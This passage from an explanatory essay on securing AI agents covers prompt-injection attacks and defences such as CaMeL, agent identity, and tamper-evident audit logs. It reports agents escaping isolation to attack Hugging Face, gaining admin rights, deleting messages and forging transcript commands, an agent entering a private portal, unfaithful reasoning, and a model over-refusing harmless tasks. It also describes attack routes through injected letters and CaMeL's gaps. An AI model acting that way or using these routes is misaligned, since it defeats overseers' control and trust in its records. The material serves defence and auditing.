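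The clinic's agent is a confused deputy if it can read the whole database, because a letter may get it to fetch another patient's records. A token that covers only the letter writer's file prevents this, much as a capability would, but it doesn't control what the agent does with that file. If the agent can send mail to any address, it can still send the file to a stranger.

### Signed mail with a stranger's instruction

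Emails can be signed too, but a valid signature doesn't show who wrote each part of the message. Suppose a pharmacy that the clinic has worked with for years forwards a customer's question in a signed email, and the customer has hidden an instruction to the agent in it. The signature is valid, the clinic knows the sender, and nobody has altered the text in transit, but the instruction still came from a stranger. Even an instruction that the pharmacist wrote needs authorization, since a pharmacist may report that a drug is out of stock but may not double a dose.

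Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, attributes prompt injection to language models receiving trusted requests and untrusted text in a single stream. He named it after SQL injection, an attack on programs that paste a visitor's text into a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the text separately, so the database never treats the text as part of the command. Language models have no such separate input. Developers can mark where untrusted text begins and ends, or train a model to ignore instructions inside it, but Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) note in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that these methods depend on learned behavior and offer no firm guarantee.

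### How often injections succeed

AgentDojo is a common test with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, banking, messaging and travel environments. It also includes 35 attacker goals, planted in the data that the agent reads. Peters-Gill and colleagues split the tools in each environment among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models with no protection outside the model.

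| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed when nobody attacked |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 78.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 76.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 27.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 86.6% |

The newest models did much better than most of the older ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's low attack rate probably doesn't show that it is secure, because it completed only a quarter of its user's tasks and may fail at the attacker's tasks too. Claude Fable 5 often refused harmless tasks in this benchmark, which may have lowered its attack rate as well.

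Results also depend heavily on the setting. *ATrust* (2026) tested five other models on AgentDojo, and between 8% and 51% of attacks succeeded. For GPT-4o, an older model, the rate was 92% in the messaging environment and 11% in the travel environment. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) found that text planted in the body of an email made agents fail 3.6% of the tasks they would otherwise have passed, compared with 24.3% for text planted in a text message.

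Zero successes in 949 attempts is good evidence that the model resists these particular attacks, but a real attacker can adapt to the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against reading GPT-5.5's result as general immunity, and cite a large test with adaptive attacks in which every leading model sometimes failed. In 2025, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defenses against injections and related tricks, adapting their methods to each. Most of the defenses failed over 90% of the time, although the failure rates originally reported for most were near zero.

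Even at a 1.5% success rate, someone who sends the clinic 100 letters has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

### A plan made before the agent opens the letter

CaMeL, Google DeepMind's 2025 system, is designed to protect against injected instructions without relying on the model to resist them. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use one model as a planner, which can use tools but never reads untrusted text, and another as a reader, which sees that text but has no tools.

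Suppose Ana asks the agent to send Mr. Novak's prescription to the pharmacy named in his latest letter.

1. The planner receives Ana's request and a description of the tools, but not the letter. It writes a short program:

```
letter       = latest_letter("Novak")
address      = ask_reader("Find the pharmacy's email address", letter)
prescription = get_prescription("Novak")
send_mail(to=address, content=prescription)
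```

2. An interpreter, which is an ordinary program, runs these lines one by one. It labels the letter as untrusted.
3. The reader looks for the address in the letter. The interpreter accepts only an email address as the answer, and the address inherits the letter's label.
4. The interpreter fetches the prescription and labels it with the people allowed to read it, which in this case are the clinic's staff, Mr. Novak and the pharmacies the clinic has registered.
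5. Before sending the mail, the interpreter checks the clinic's policy. If the address belongs to a permitted reader, the mail goes out. Otherwise the interpreter asks Ana.

If the letter contains a hidden instruction to send out every patient's file, the planner never sees it and the reader cannot carry it out. The letter can at most supply a false address. As the DeepMind researchers pointed out, Willison's original proposal would have sent the prescription there because it had no labels or policy check.

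The clinic now relies on the interpreter, the labels and the policies to protect against injected instructions, and people can review all three. Somebody has to write the policies and keep them up to date. The CaMeL paper warns that people who have to approve too many actions start approving everything. If one in five of the clinic's 200 daily letters needed approval, the staff would have to handle 40 requests a day.

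### What CaMeL costs

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) reports that CaMeL completed 67% of AgentDojo's tasks in early tests. Later studies that ran CaMeL's published code got lower figures. *SecureClaw* (2026) and *AgentSys* (2026) ran it on the whole benchmark. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) used only the 16 banking tasks, but ran them with and without CaMeL's policy checks.

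| Study | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| SecureClaw | 0 of 629 | 30% |
| AgentSys | 0% | 30% |
| Garby and colleagues, policy checks off | 5 of 622 | 67–71% |
| Garby and colleagues, policy checks on | 0 of 588 | 37.5% |

All three studies present rival systems, so the researchers had little reason to make CaMeL perform as well as it could. CaMeL's planner also needs more detailed tool descriptions than AgentDojo normally provides, because it has to write code that handles a tool's output before that output is available. The banking comparison is the most informative because only the policy checks changed. The checks cut the number of completed tasks nearly in half, although the exact figure is uncertain with so few tasks.

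In AgentSys's tests, CaMeL also required more computation, using 6.09 million tokens compared with about 2.4 to 2.6 million for two other defenses that work outside the model.

A strict policy can't allow some of the lost tasks, such as paying a bill read from a file, because the payee comes from untrusted text and sending money requires trusted input. Garby and colleagues built an agent that can declare in its plan, before it reads anything, that it will accept a particular untrusted value for a particular purpose. With GPT-5.2, this agent completed 75% of the banking tasks. Across three models, only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded. Both exploited the fact that a label shows where a bill came from but not whether the money is owed. The user had asked the agent to pay as instructed in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

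CaMeL may reduce task completion less as models improve. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a set of industrial maintenance tasks. CaMeL without policies lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across all five, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest.

### Gaps in the guarantee

Garby and colleagues found ways for secret information to slip past CaMeL's labels. Here is one of them, adapted to the clinic. Suppose the secret is whether a patient has diabetes, and a program does the following:

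1. It sets A and B to "yes". Both are public.
2. If the patient has diabetes, it sets A to "no". Since this depends on the secret, A becomes secret.
3. If A is "yes", it sets B to "no".
4. If B is "yes", it sends a message to an outsider.

If the patient has diabetes, the program skips step 3, so B is still "yes" and labeled public, and the message goes out. If the patient doesn't have diabetes, B becomes "no" and nothing goes out. The outsider learns the diagnosis from whether a message arrives. The planner doesn't read the letter, so an injected letter can't add these lines to the plan. An attacker would have to find a plan that already works this way. Garby and colleagues wrote a language for agents and used a proof-checking program to verify that its labels don't have this kind of gap.

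Another gap appears when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave CaMeL to each of three agents, one that searched a database, one that sent messages and one that coordinated the work. Their task was to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague called Julie. The researchers planted an instruction in the database. The search agent and the coordinator kept to their plans, but the coordinator copied the summary into its request to the messaging agent. That agent's planner treated the whole request as trusted, so the agent sent the data to an outside address as well as to Julie.

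Giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the success rate of the full set of attacks to 0.5% for GPT-4.1 and 0.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every attack that still succeeded worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues then made agents pass requests and data to each other separately, with an interpreter that rejects any request containing a tool's output. None of the attacks succeeded after this change, but it lowered the completion rate on the industrial maintenance tasks by another 3.2 points on average.

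Attackers can also exploit choices that the plan leaves open. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to agents that click and type on an ordinary screen. Since the planner can't see the screen, it has to prepare for everything that might appear there. Its plans contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 in AgentDojo. The researchers put a fake cookie notice in an advertisement. The plan already had a branch for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the fake one and was taken to the attacker's website. Neither of the two additional checks they tried reliably stopped such attacks.

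Foerster and colleagues report that the design keeps up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but that figure counts a task as completed if any of five attempts succeeded. On the first attempt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed only 28% of the tasks it could do without the protection.

CaMeL also assumes that the original request is trustworthy. Tallam and Miller object that someone might trick a user into pasting a harmful request. They add that an agent's summary of a document may repeat an instruction hidden in the document, and the person reading the summary may follow it.

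The clinic has a more basic difficulty, because Ana tells the agent only once to answer the mail, and the letters determine what it does next. The clinic could write a fixed plan for each common type of letter, such as a request for an appointment or a repeat prescription, and have the agent pass everything else to the staff. A dishonest letter could still trigger the wrong plan, but it couldn't make the agent do anything outside the plans. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Willison (2025) discusses a paper by eleven researchers who recommend this kind of restriction.

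### Whose identity an agent should use

Engineers disagree about whether an agent should have its own identity or borrow its user's. Borrowing is simple and limits the agent to what its user can do. But if a clinic's agent uses Ana's login, it can do everything she can, including things she would never delegate. The database would record the agent's queries under her name, and the clinic couldn't lock the agent out without locking her out too. The agent would also have no identity to borrow at night, when nobody is logged in.

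If the agent has its own identity, the clinic can restrict it, revoke its access and see what it did. But an agent that serves ten nurses needs enough authority to do what any of them might ask, so it has the same problem as Hardy's compiler. The token in the earlier example avoids both problems by naming both Ana and the agent, so the server can allow only what both of them may do. If Ana may read and change only her patients' files, and the agent may read any file but change none, the agent can read only her patients' files when it works for her.

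When agents delegate to other agents, each handover should keep or narrow these limits. *Bounded Agents* (2026) enforces such limits outside the model. Its tests inserted harmful tool calls directly, as if an attacker had already taken over the model, so the results depended mainly on the limits rather than on the model's resistance to attack. With the limits in place, the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by 8.6 percentage points, even with simulated approvals for actions that needed a person's consent.

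The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is still collecting views on these questions. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents* reports that the paper proposes a project to adapt existing identity systems to agents and asks companies and government bodies how this should work. The concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a talk on NIST's next steps.

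The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has more concrete rules. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2025) makes authorization optional. Tool servers that support it over the web should follow the protocol's OAuth rules, but tools that run as programs on the agent's own machine should not. The July 2026 revision, Model Context Protocol (2026), recommends that a program identify itself by publishing a description at a web address, and discourages the older method of registering itself with each login service. According to the IT company Sage IT, the revision also requires servers to check that a token was issued for them.

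These rules identify an account or a program, but not the model behind it. If the clinic replaced its agent's weights, the same key would still produce valid signatures. A signed report from trusted hardware could tie the key to particular weights, but the database server would have to request one.

The rules also don't help with agents that don't identify themselves to a website. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent accessed non-public files on an Australian Medicare statistics portal, according to the Australian government's account in Coker (2026), *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026) notes that the portal also offered public statistics to anonymous visitors, so keeping the other files private depended on the portal's own access rules.

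## Tamper-evident audit logs

Access rules stop only the actions that somebody thought to forbid. To find out what an agent did within those rules, the clinic needs an audit log, a record of events in the order they happened. People must be able to rely on this log even if an intruder takes over the machine that writes it. Software on that machine can't stop the intruder from deleting files, so the realistic goal is tamper evidence, meaning that someone else can detect any later change to an entry.

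### From a plain file to a hash chain

Suppose the clinic's server adds a line to a text file whenever the agent reads a record or sends a letter. An intruder with full control of the server can change, add or remove any line, and the file will look normal.

In a hash chain, each entry comes with a hash that covers both the entry and the previous hash:

Y₅ = H(Y₄, entry 5).

Changing entry 3 changes its hash, Y₃, and every hash after it, as with an old commit in Git. But computing a hash requires no secret, so the intruder can recompute all of them. The chain helps only if someone else has a copy of one of the hashes. If a second computer stored Y₁₀₀ on Friday, and the intruder breaks in on Monday after entry 130, they can rewrite entries 101 to 130 without anyone noticing, but not the first 100.

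### Keys that the machine erases

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, protect the most recent entries too, using keys that the server destroys as it goes. The method, which also appears in Schneier and Kelsey's *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, works like this:

1. Before logging starts, the server and a trusted machine agree on a secret key, A₁.
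2. For the first entry, the server computes the chain hash Y₁ and a message authentication code for it with the key A₁.
3. The server computes the next key, A₂ = H(A₁), and erases A₁. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every entry.

The trusted machine kept A₁, so it can compute all the later keys and check every code. An intruder who breaks in after entry 130 finds only A₁₃₁. Nobody can run the hash backwards to get A₁₃₀, so the intruder can't make a valid code for an altered version of any earlier entry.

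The intruder can still do several things:

- **Write false entries from 131 onward.** The server now logs whatever the intruder wants, and no cryptographic method prevents this.
- **Delete entries.** The trusted machine will notice a gap in the middle, or a missing file, the next time it sees the log.
- **Cut off the end.** Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, point out that an intruder can delete entries 121 to 130, which show the break-in, and log nothing more. What remains is a valid log of 120 entries. Unless the trusted machine knows how many entries to expect, it can't tell that there were ever more.

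Ma and Tsudik solve this by combining the codes into a single running code for the whole log and erasing the individual ones. To cut the log back to entry 120, the intruder would need the running code from that point, which the server has already erased.

They also describe an attack that goes undetected if someone checks only the latest code. The intruder, who has A₁₃₁, alters entry 125, recomputes the chain from there, and adds entry 131 with a valid code. The latest code passes, but checking each code would reveal the change because those for entries 125 to 130 no longer match.

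Schneier and Kelsey note that none of this is necessary if the server has a fast, reliable connection to the trusted machine and can send each entry there at once. The clinic should do that, and use erased keys to protect entries that are waiting to be sent. Preventing deletion, rather than just detecting it, takes hardware that can't erase, such as write-once disks or paper. Schneier and Kelsey mention Cliff Stoll, who attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose.

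### Proofs from a Merkle tree

To check an entry in a hash chain, an auditor has to follow the chain from that entry to a hash they trust. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that this might take 800 megabytes of data in a log of 80 million events. The paper's log keeps its entries in a Merkle tree, which represents the whole list with one root hash, and the same check takes only 3 kilobytes. The operator signs a new root whenever the log grows.

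Suppose the log has eight entries with the hashes h₁ to h₈. Write h₁₂ for the hash of h₁ and h₂ together, h₁₂₃₄ for the hash of h₁₂ and h₃₄, and so on. To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the operator supplies the entry and three hashes: h₄, h₁₂ and h₅₆₇₈. The auditor then works up the tree:

- h₃ = H(entry 3)
- h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)
- h₁₂₃₄ = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)
- root = H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆₇₈)

If the result matches the signed root, entry 3 is in the log. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to this inclusion proof. For a log of 2²⁰ (about a million) entries, the proof contains 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes.

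An auditor who saw the log yesterday also wants to know that today's log still begins with the same entries. Suppose yesterday's log had six entries, so its root was H(h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆). The operator supplies h₁₂₃₄, h₅₆ and h₇₈. The auditor uses the first two to recompute yesterday's root, and all three to compute today's:

H(h₁₂₃₄, H(h₅₆, h₇₈)).

If both match, the old log is a prefix of the new one. The hashes h₁₂₃₄ and h₅₆ fix the first six entries, and the same two values went into both roots, so changing an old entry would have required a collision. This is called a consistency proof. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) gives an upper limit on its length, which works out to 21 hashes for a million entries.

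By itself, a Merkle tree protects no more entries than a hash chain. An intruder who takes over the machine and its signing key can still rewrite everything since the last root that an outsider holds, and can write false entries from the takeover on. But the proofs are so small that outsiders can collect and check a new root every minute, which leaves the intruder only a minute's worth of entries to rewrite.

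### Two versions of one log

A dishonest operator could keep two logs. Suppose the agent sent a patient's file to a stranger, and the clinic's hosting company wants to hide this. It could show the clinic a log where entry 7 is an ordinary appointment letter and show the police the log with the real entry. Each log has a signed root, and every proof passes because each party sees only one version. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol doesn't prevent this and that users have to trust the log's operator as a result.

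Crosby and Wallach have auditors exchange the signed roots they receive and demand consistency proofs between them. If two logs differ in entry 7, no such proof exists, and the signatures show that the operator signed both roots.

Independent witnesses can make the comparison before anyone relies on a root. Each witness stores the last root it signed for a log. When the operator presents a new root, the witness requires a consistency proof and adds its signature only if the proof passes. Users reject any root that too few witnesses have signed.

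If there are n witnesses and users require k signatures, any two groups of k witnesses share at least 2k − n members. With four witnesses and three required signatures, at least two witnesses would have to sign both of two conflicting roots. An honest witness never does that, so the operator would need two dishonest ones. The same arithmetic lets four parties tolerate one traitor in Byzantine agreement. An operator could still show somebody an old root, so witnesses should also sign the time.

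Witnesses don't have to read the entries, so a log can have witnesses even if its contents are confidential. Neighboring clinics could witness each other's logs. Schneier and Kelsey proposed something similar for ordinary machines, which would regularly record each other's latest hashes in their own logs.

### DigiNotar and Certificate Transparency

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that signs certificates linking websites to their public keys. A browser accepts a website's certificate if any authority it trusts has signed it. *Black Tulip* (2012), the final report by Fox-IT, the security company that investigated the case, describes how an intruder entered DigiNotar's network on June 17, 2011, and issued the first false certificate on July 10. DigiNotar discovered the break-in on July 19, revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month believed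 it had contained the intrusion, but it had missed a certificate for google.com. By the time someone posted that certificate publicly on August 28, attackers had been using it for weeks to intercept traffic between Google and users who were almost all in Iran.

The false certificates had valid signatures, so browsers accepted them. DigiNotar's logs were little help because most of them were on servers the intruder controlled. Fox-IT found signs of tampering and concluded that the absence of suspicious entries proved nothing. Fox-IT identified 531 false certificates, but Laurie writes in *Certificate Transparency* that the full number may never be known.

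A better record came from the victims' browsers. Many browsers check with the authority that a certificate is still valid, and the log of those checks contained requests about the false Google certificate from 298,140 internet addresses. Fox-IT treats this as a rough estimate of the number of victims, since several people can share an address and some old browsers never make this check.

Certificate Transparency, a system of public Merkle-tree logs, was a response to this and similar attacks. When an authority submits a certificate, a log returns a signed promise to publish it. Many browsers now reject certificates without promises from at least two logs. Website owners can watch the logs for certificates they never ordered. The blog ImperialViolet (2012) notes that a log might not publish a certificate as promised, which is one reason to require several independent logs. Anyone who holds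 a promise can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log can't supply one, the signed promise is evidence against the log.

In 2025 these logs exposed unauthorized certificates that checking signatures alone would not have caught. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes how Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, issued twelve certificates for a Cloudflare internet address without Cloudflare's permission. The signatures were valid, and Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, though the major browsers from Google, Apple and Mozilla did not. Fina said the certificates were internal tests, and Cloudflare found no evidence of abuse.

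The first certificate dated from February 2024, but Cloudflare didn't react until September 3, 2025, when Zhang (2025), in *Incident Report*, described the certificates on a public mailing list. Cloudflare runs one of the public logs and sells alerts to customers whose domains appear in unexpected certificates. Its own alerts didn't cover certificates for numerical addresses. It had also left alerts off for some domains because it had too many names to review every alert by hand. Outsiders had sent two earlier reports to its bug-reporting program that week, but the staff misjudged both.

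### What an agent's log has to hold

To reconstruct what the clinic's agent did with a letter, an investigator needs more than the reply.

| What to record | Why an investigator needs it |
|---|---|
| Hashes of the weights, chat template and serving software | The clinic may have replaced the model since |
| The full context: standing instructions, memory notes, the letter and everything else the model received | One sentence in an old note may explain a wrong address |
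| The random seed, temperature and other settings | Without them, a rerun may choose different words |
| Every tool request and its exact result | The database may give a different answer today |
| The user, the agent, the permissions in force and any human approval | They show whether the action was authorized, and by whom |
| The access rules and filters that were active | They show whether a safeguard failed or was switched off |

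The Decoder reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, has proposed a similar list of questions for investigating incidents. The questions include which models took part, under what conditions, and which safeguards were active.

With these records, an investigator can run the letter through the model again, using the recorded tool results instead of calling the real tools so that the rerun doesn't send another letter. They can then change one thing at a time. If removing a particular memory note makes the wrong address disappear, the note probably caused the error. An exact rerun requires doing the arithmetic in the same order as the original, but even without one, the recorded output shows what the agent sent.

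If the clinic rents the model from a provider, it can record only the version name that the provider reports, unless it also gets an attestation.

The agent shouldn't write this log, because it could write false entries. The database and the mail server should record each request they receive, under a shared number for the letter. They should also write one entry before each action and another after it. If the server crashes in between, staff will see the first entry without the second and know to check whether the letter went out.

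### Volume, privacy and deletion

An agent's log grows quickly because the model processes its whole context again at each step. Suppose a letter takes 20 steps, and each adds 1,000 tokens to the context. Storing the whole context at every step takes 210,000 tokens, but storing each new piece once and referring to it by its hash takes 20,000. At roughly 4 bytes per token and 200 letters a day, the first method uses about 60 gigabytes a year and the second about 6. Writing the entries is rarely a bottleneck. Crosby and Wallach logged 1,750 events per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing.

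A complete log is also a second copy of the patients' records, so the clinic has to encrypt it. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, every entry has its own encryption key, which depends on the entry's type. The trusted machine can give an auditor the keys for, say, all permission entries without revealing any letters. The hash chain covers the encrypted text, so the auditor can check the entire chain, including the entries they can't read.

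Patients may have a legal right to have their data deleted, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can change. The usual solution is to put only a hash of each letter in the log and keep the letter elsewhere. The clinic can then delete the letter, and the proofs still work. A plain hash doesn't protect a short entry such as a dose, because anyone can hash every plausible dose and see which one matches. The clinic should therefore add a long random number to each entry before hashing it, and delete that number along with the text.

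Crosby and Wallach's design also lets an operator delete old entries and prove that it deleted nothing else. Each node of the tree stores a summary of the entries below it, and the node's hash covers that summary. For the clinic, the summary could be the latest date on which any of those entries must still be kept. If the clinic deletes a whole branch, an auditor can see from the remaining node that all the deadlines had passed.

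Deletion destroys evidence. If a clinic deletes a patient's letter that contained a hidden instruction, the log proves that the letter existed but can't show what was in it.

### Reconstructing the work of 1,200 agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation during a hacking test attacked Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research reconstructed much of what happened from two sets of records.

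The agents had communicated by creating folders in a storage area for software packages, with their messages in the folder names. The storage area kept what they wrote, although nobody had designed it as a log. About 1.2 million entries were pieces of more than 70,000 messages and files from roughly 1,200 agents. The other source was about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning.

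The investigators checked the transcripts and the message board against each other. They picked 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the message board, and that the transcripts contained a little over 90% of that activity because many had small gaps. Individual actions had no timestamps, so the investigators estimated the times and tested their method on 20 actions for which OpenAI could retrieve the exact time.

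Wijk and colleagues could not fully establish whether anyone had altered the messages. They saw agents try to edit or delete some, but saw none succeed. However, agents had gained administrator rights on machines that ran the storage system by July 19, before OpenAI copied the message board on July 20. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents changed the messages in any important way, but can't rule it out. If an outside machine had stored a signed root every hour from the start, they could have checked whether the messages had been altered.

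Some activity never reached these records because the agents also passed files and messages through outside services. The investigators believe these services carried only a small share of the traffic. Certificates can also go unlogged. Cloudflare calls its discovery lucky because Fina happened to log its certificates, and most of the programs that look up internet addresses would have accepted them unlogged. To make a log more complete, the clinic has to close the other routes, for example by letting the agent's machine connect only to servers that record its requests.

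Reading the records was also hard. Many transcripts contained several million tokens. Even at one million each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and left most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. The model made mistakes, once leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Copies of the same model had taken part in the incident, so the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose, though they found no instance of this.

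### False entries and stated reasons

If a clerk enters a wrong dose, the log preserves it like any other entry. Staff can add a correction, but the original entry must stay unchanged, because if staff could edit entries to fix mistakes, they could also do so to hide them.

A model's written reasoning can be false in the same way. Many models write out their thinking before they answer, and an investigator would look there for the reason behind a wrong letter. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint to a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models have long since been superseded, but the experiment shows that a log can contain all of a model's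 written reasoning and still omit what determined the answer.

In the July 2026 incident, some records of actions were also false, because agents found a way to run a different command from the one that appeared in their transcript. Wijk and colleagues estimate that over 7% of the transcripts contained such substitutions. All the ones they found were small experiments and easy to spot, but they note that a sufficiently successful forgery might not be visible in a transcript. A log written by the server that received the command would have shown what ran.

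The rerun with one change is therefore better evidence of a cause than the model's own explanation, though the written reasoning still helps in deciding what to change.

### Reading the log in time

Crosby and Wallach point out that nobody can detect tampering in a log that nobody examines. Problems in the recorded events also go unnoticed unless someone or something checks the log. If the clinic holds each outgoing letter for an hour, a program can check the log entries against a few rules in that time, such as that every address must appear in the patient database, and stop any letter that breaks one. By the time of a report the next morning, the letter would already have been sent.

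The rules also have to be precise, because staff may start ignoring alerts if too many are false, just as they may approve requests without checking them if they get too many. Cloudflare's alerts failed partly for this reason.

### What the law requires and what an auditor can check

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and the organizations that use such systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. These duties were due to begin in August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment that entered into force in July 2026 delayed them to December 2, 2027, for most high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028, for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules.

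An agent that decides which emergency patients need help first would count as high-risk, while one that only books appointments probably would not. The Act doesn't prescribe hash chains or witnesses, so a plain text file could meet the record-keeping rule. Six months of logs may also be too short for a fault that goes unnoticed for longer, such as a false patient record.

In the United States, Illinois will require annual independent audits of large AI developers from 2028. How much such an audit can establish depends on the logs. With a complete copy of a log and roots from independent witnesses, an auditor can verify that:

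- nobody has changed, removed or reordered entries since the witnesses signed;
- the recorded hash of the weights matches the model that passed the safety tests;
- each recorded action had the required permission, and any approval came before the action.

The auditor can't tell from the log alone whether the entries were true when the system wrote them, whether the system recorded every action, or why the model acted as it did.

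Who selects the entries also matters. Wijk and colleagues first worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the attack, and they substantially revised their report after receiving a broader set. An inclusion proof would show that each selected entry was genuine, but not that the selection was fair. If the signed root comes with the total number of entries, the auditor can pick entry numbers at random and demand those entries instead.

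To look for missing entries, the auditor needs records that the operator doesn't control. If the local pharmacy received 31 letters from the clinic in a week and the log contains 30, one letter went out by an unlogged route.
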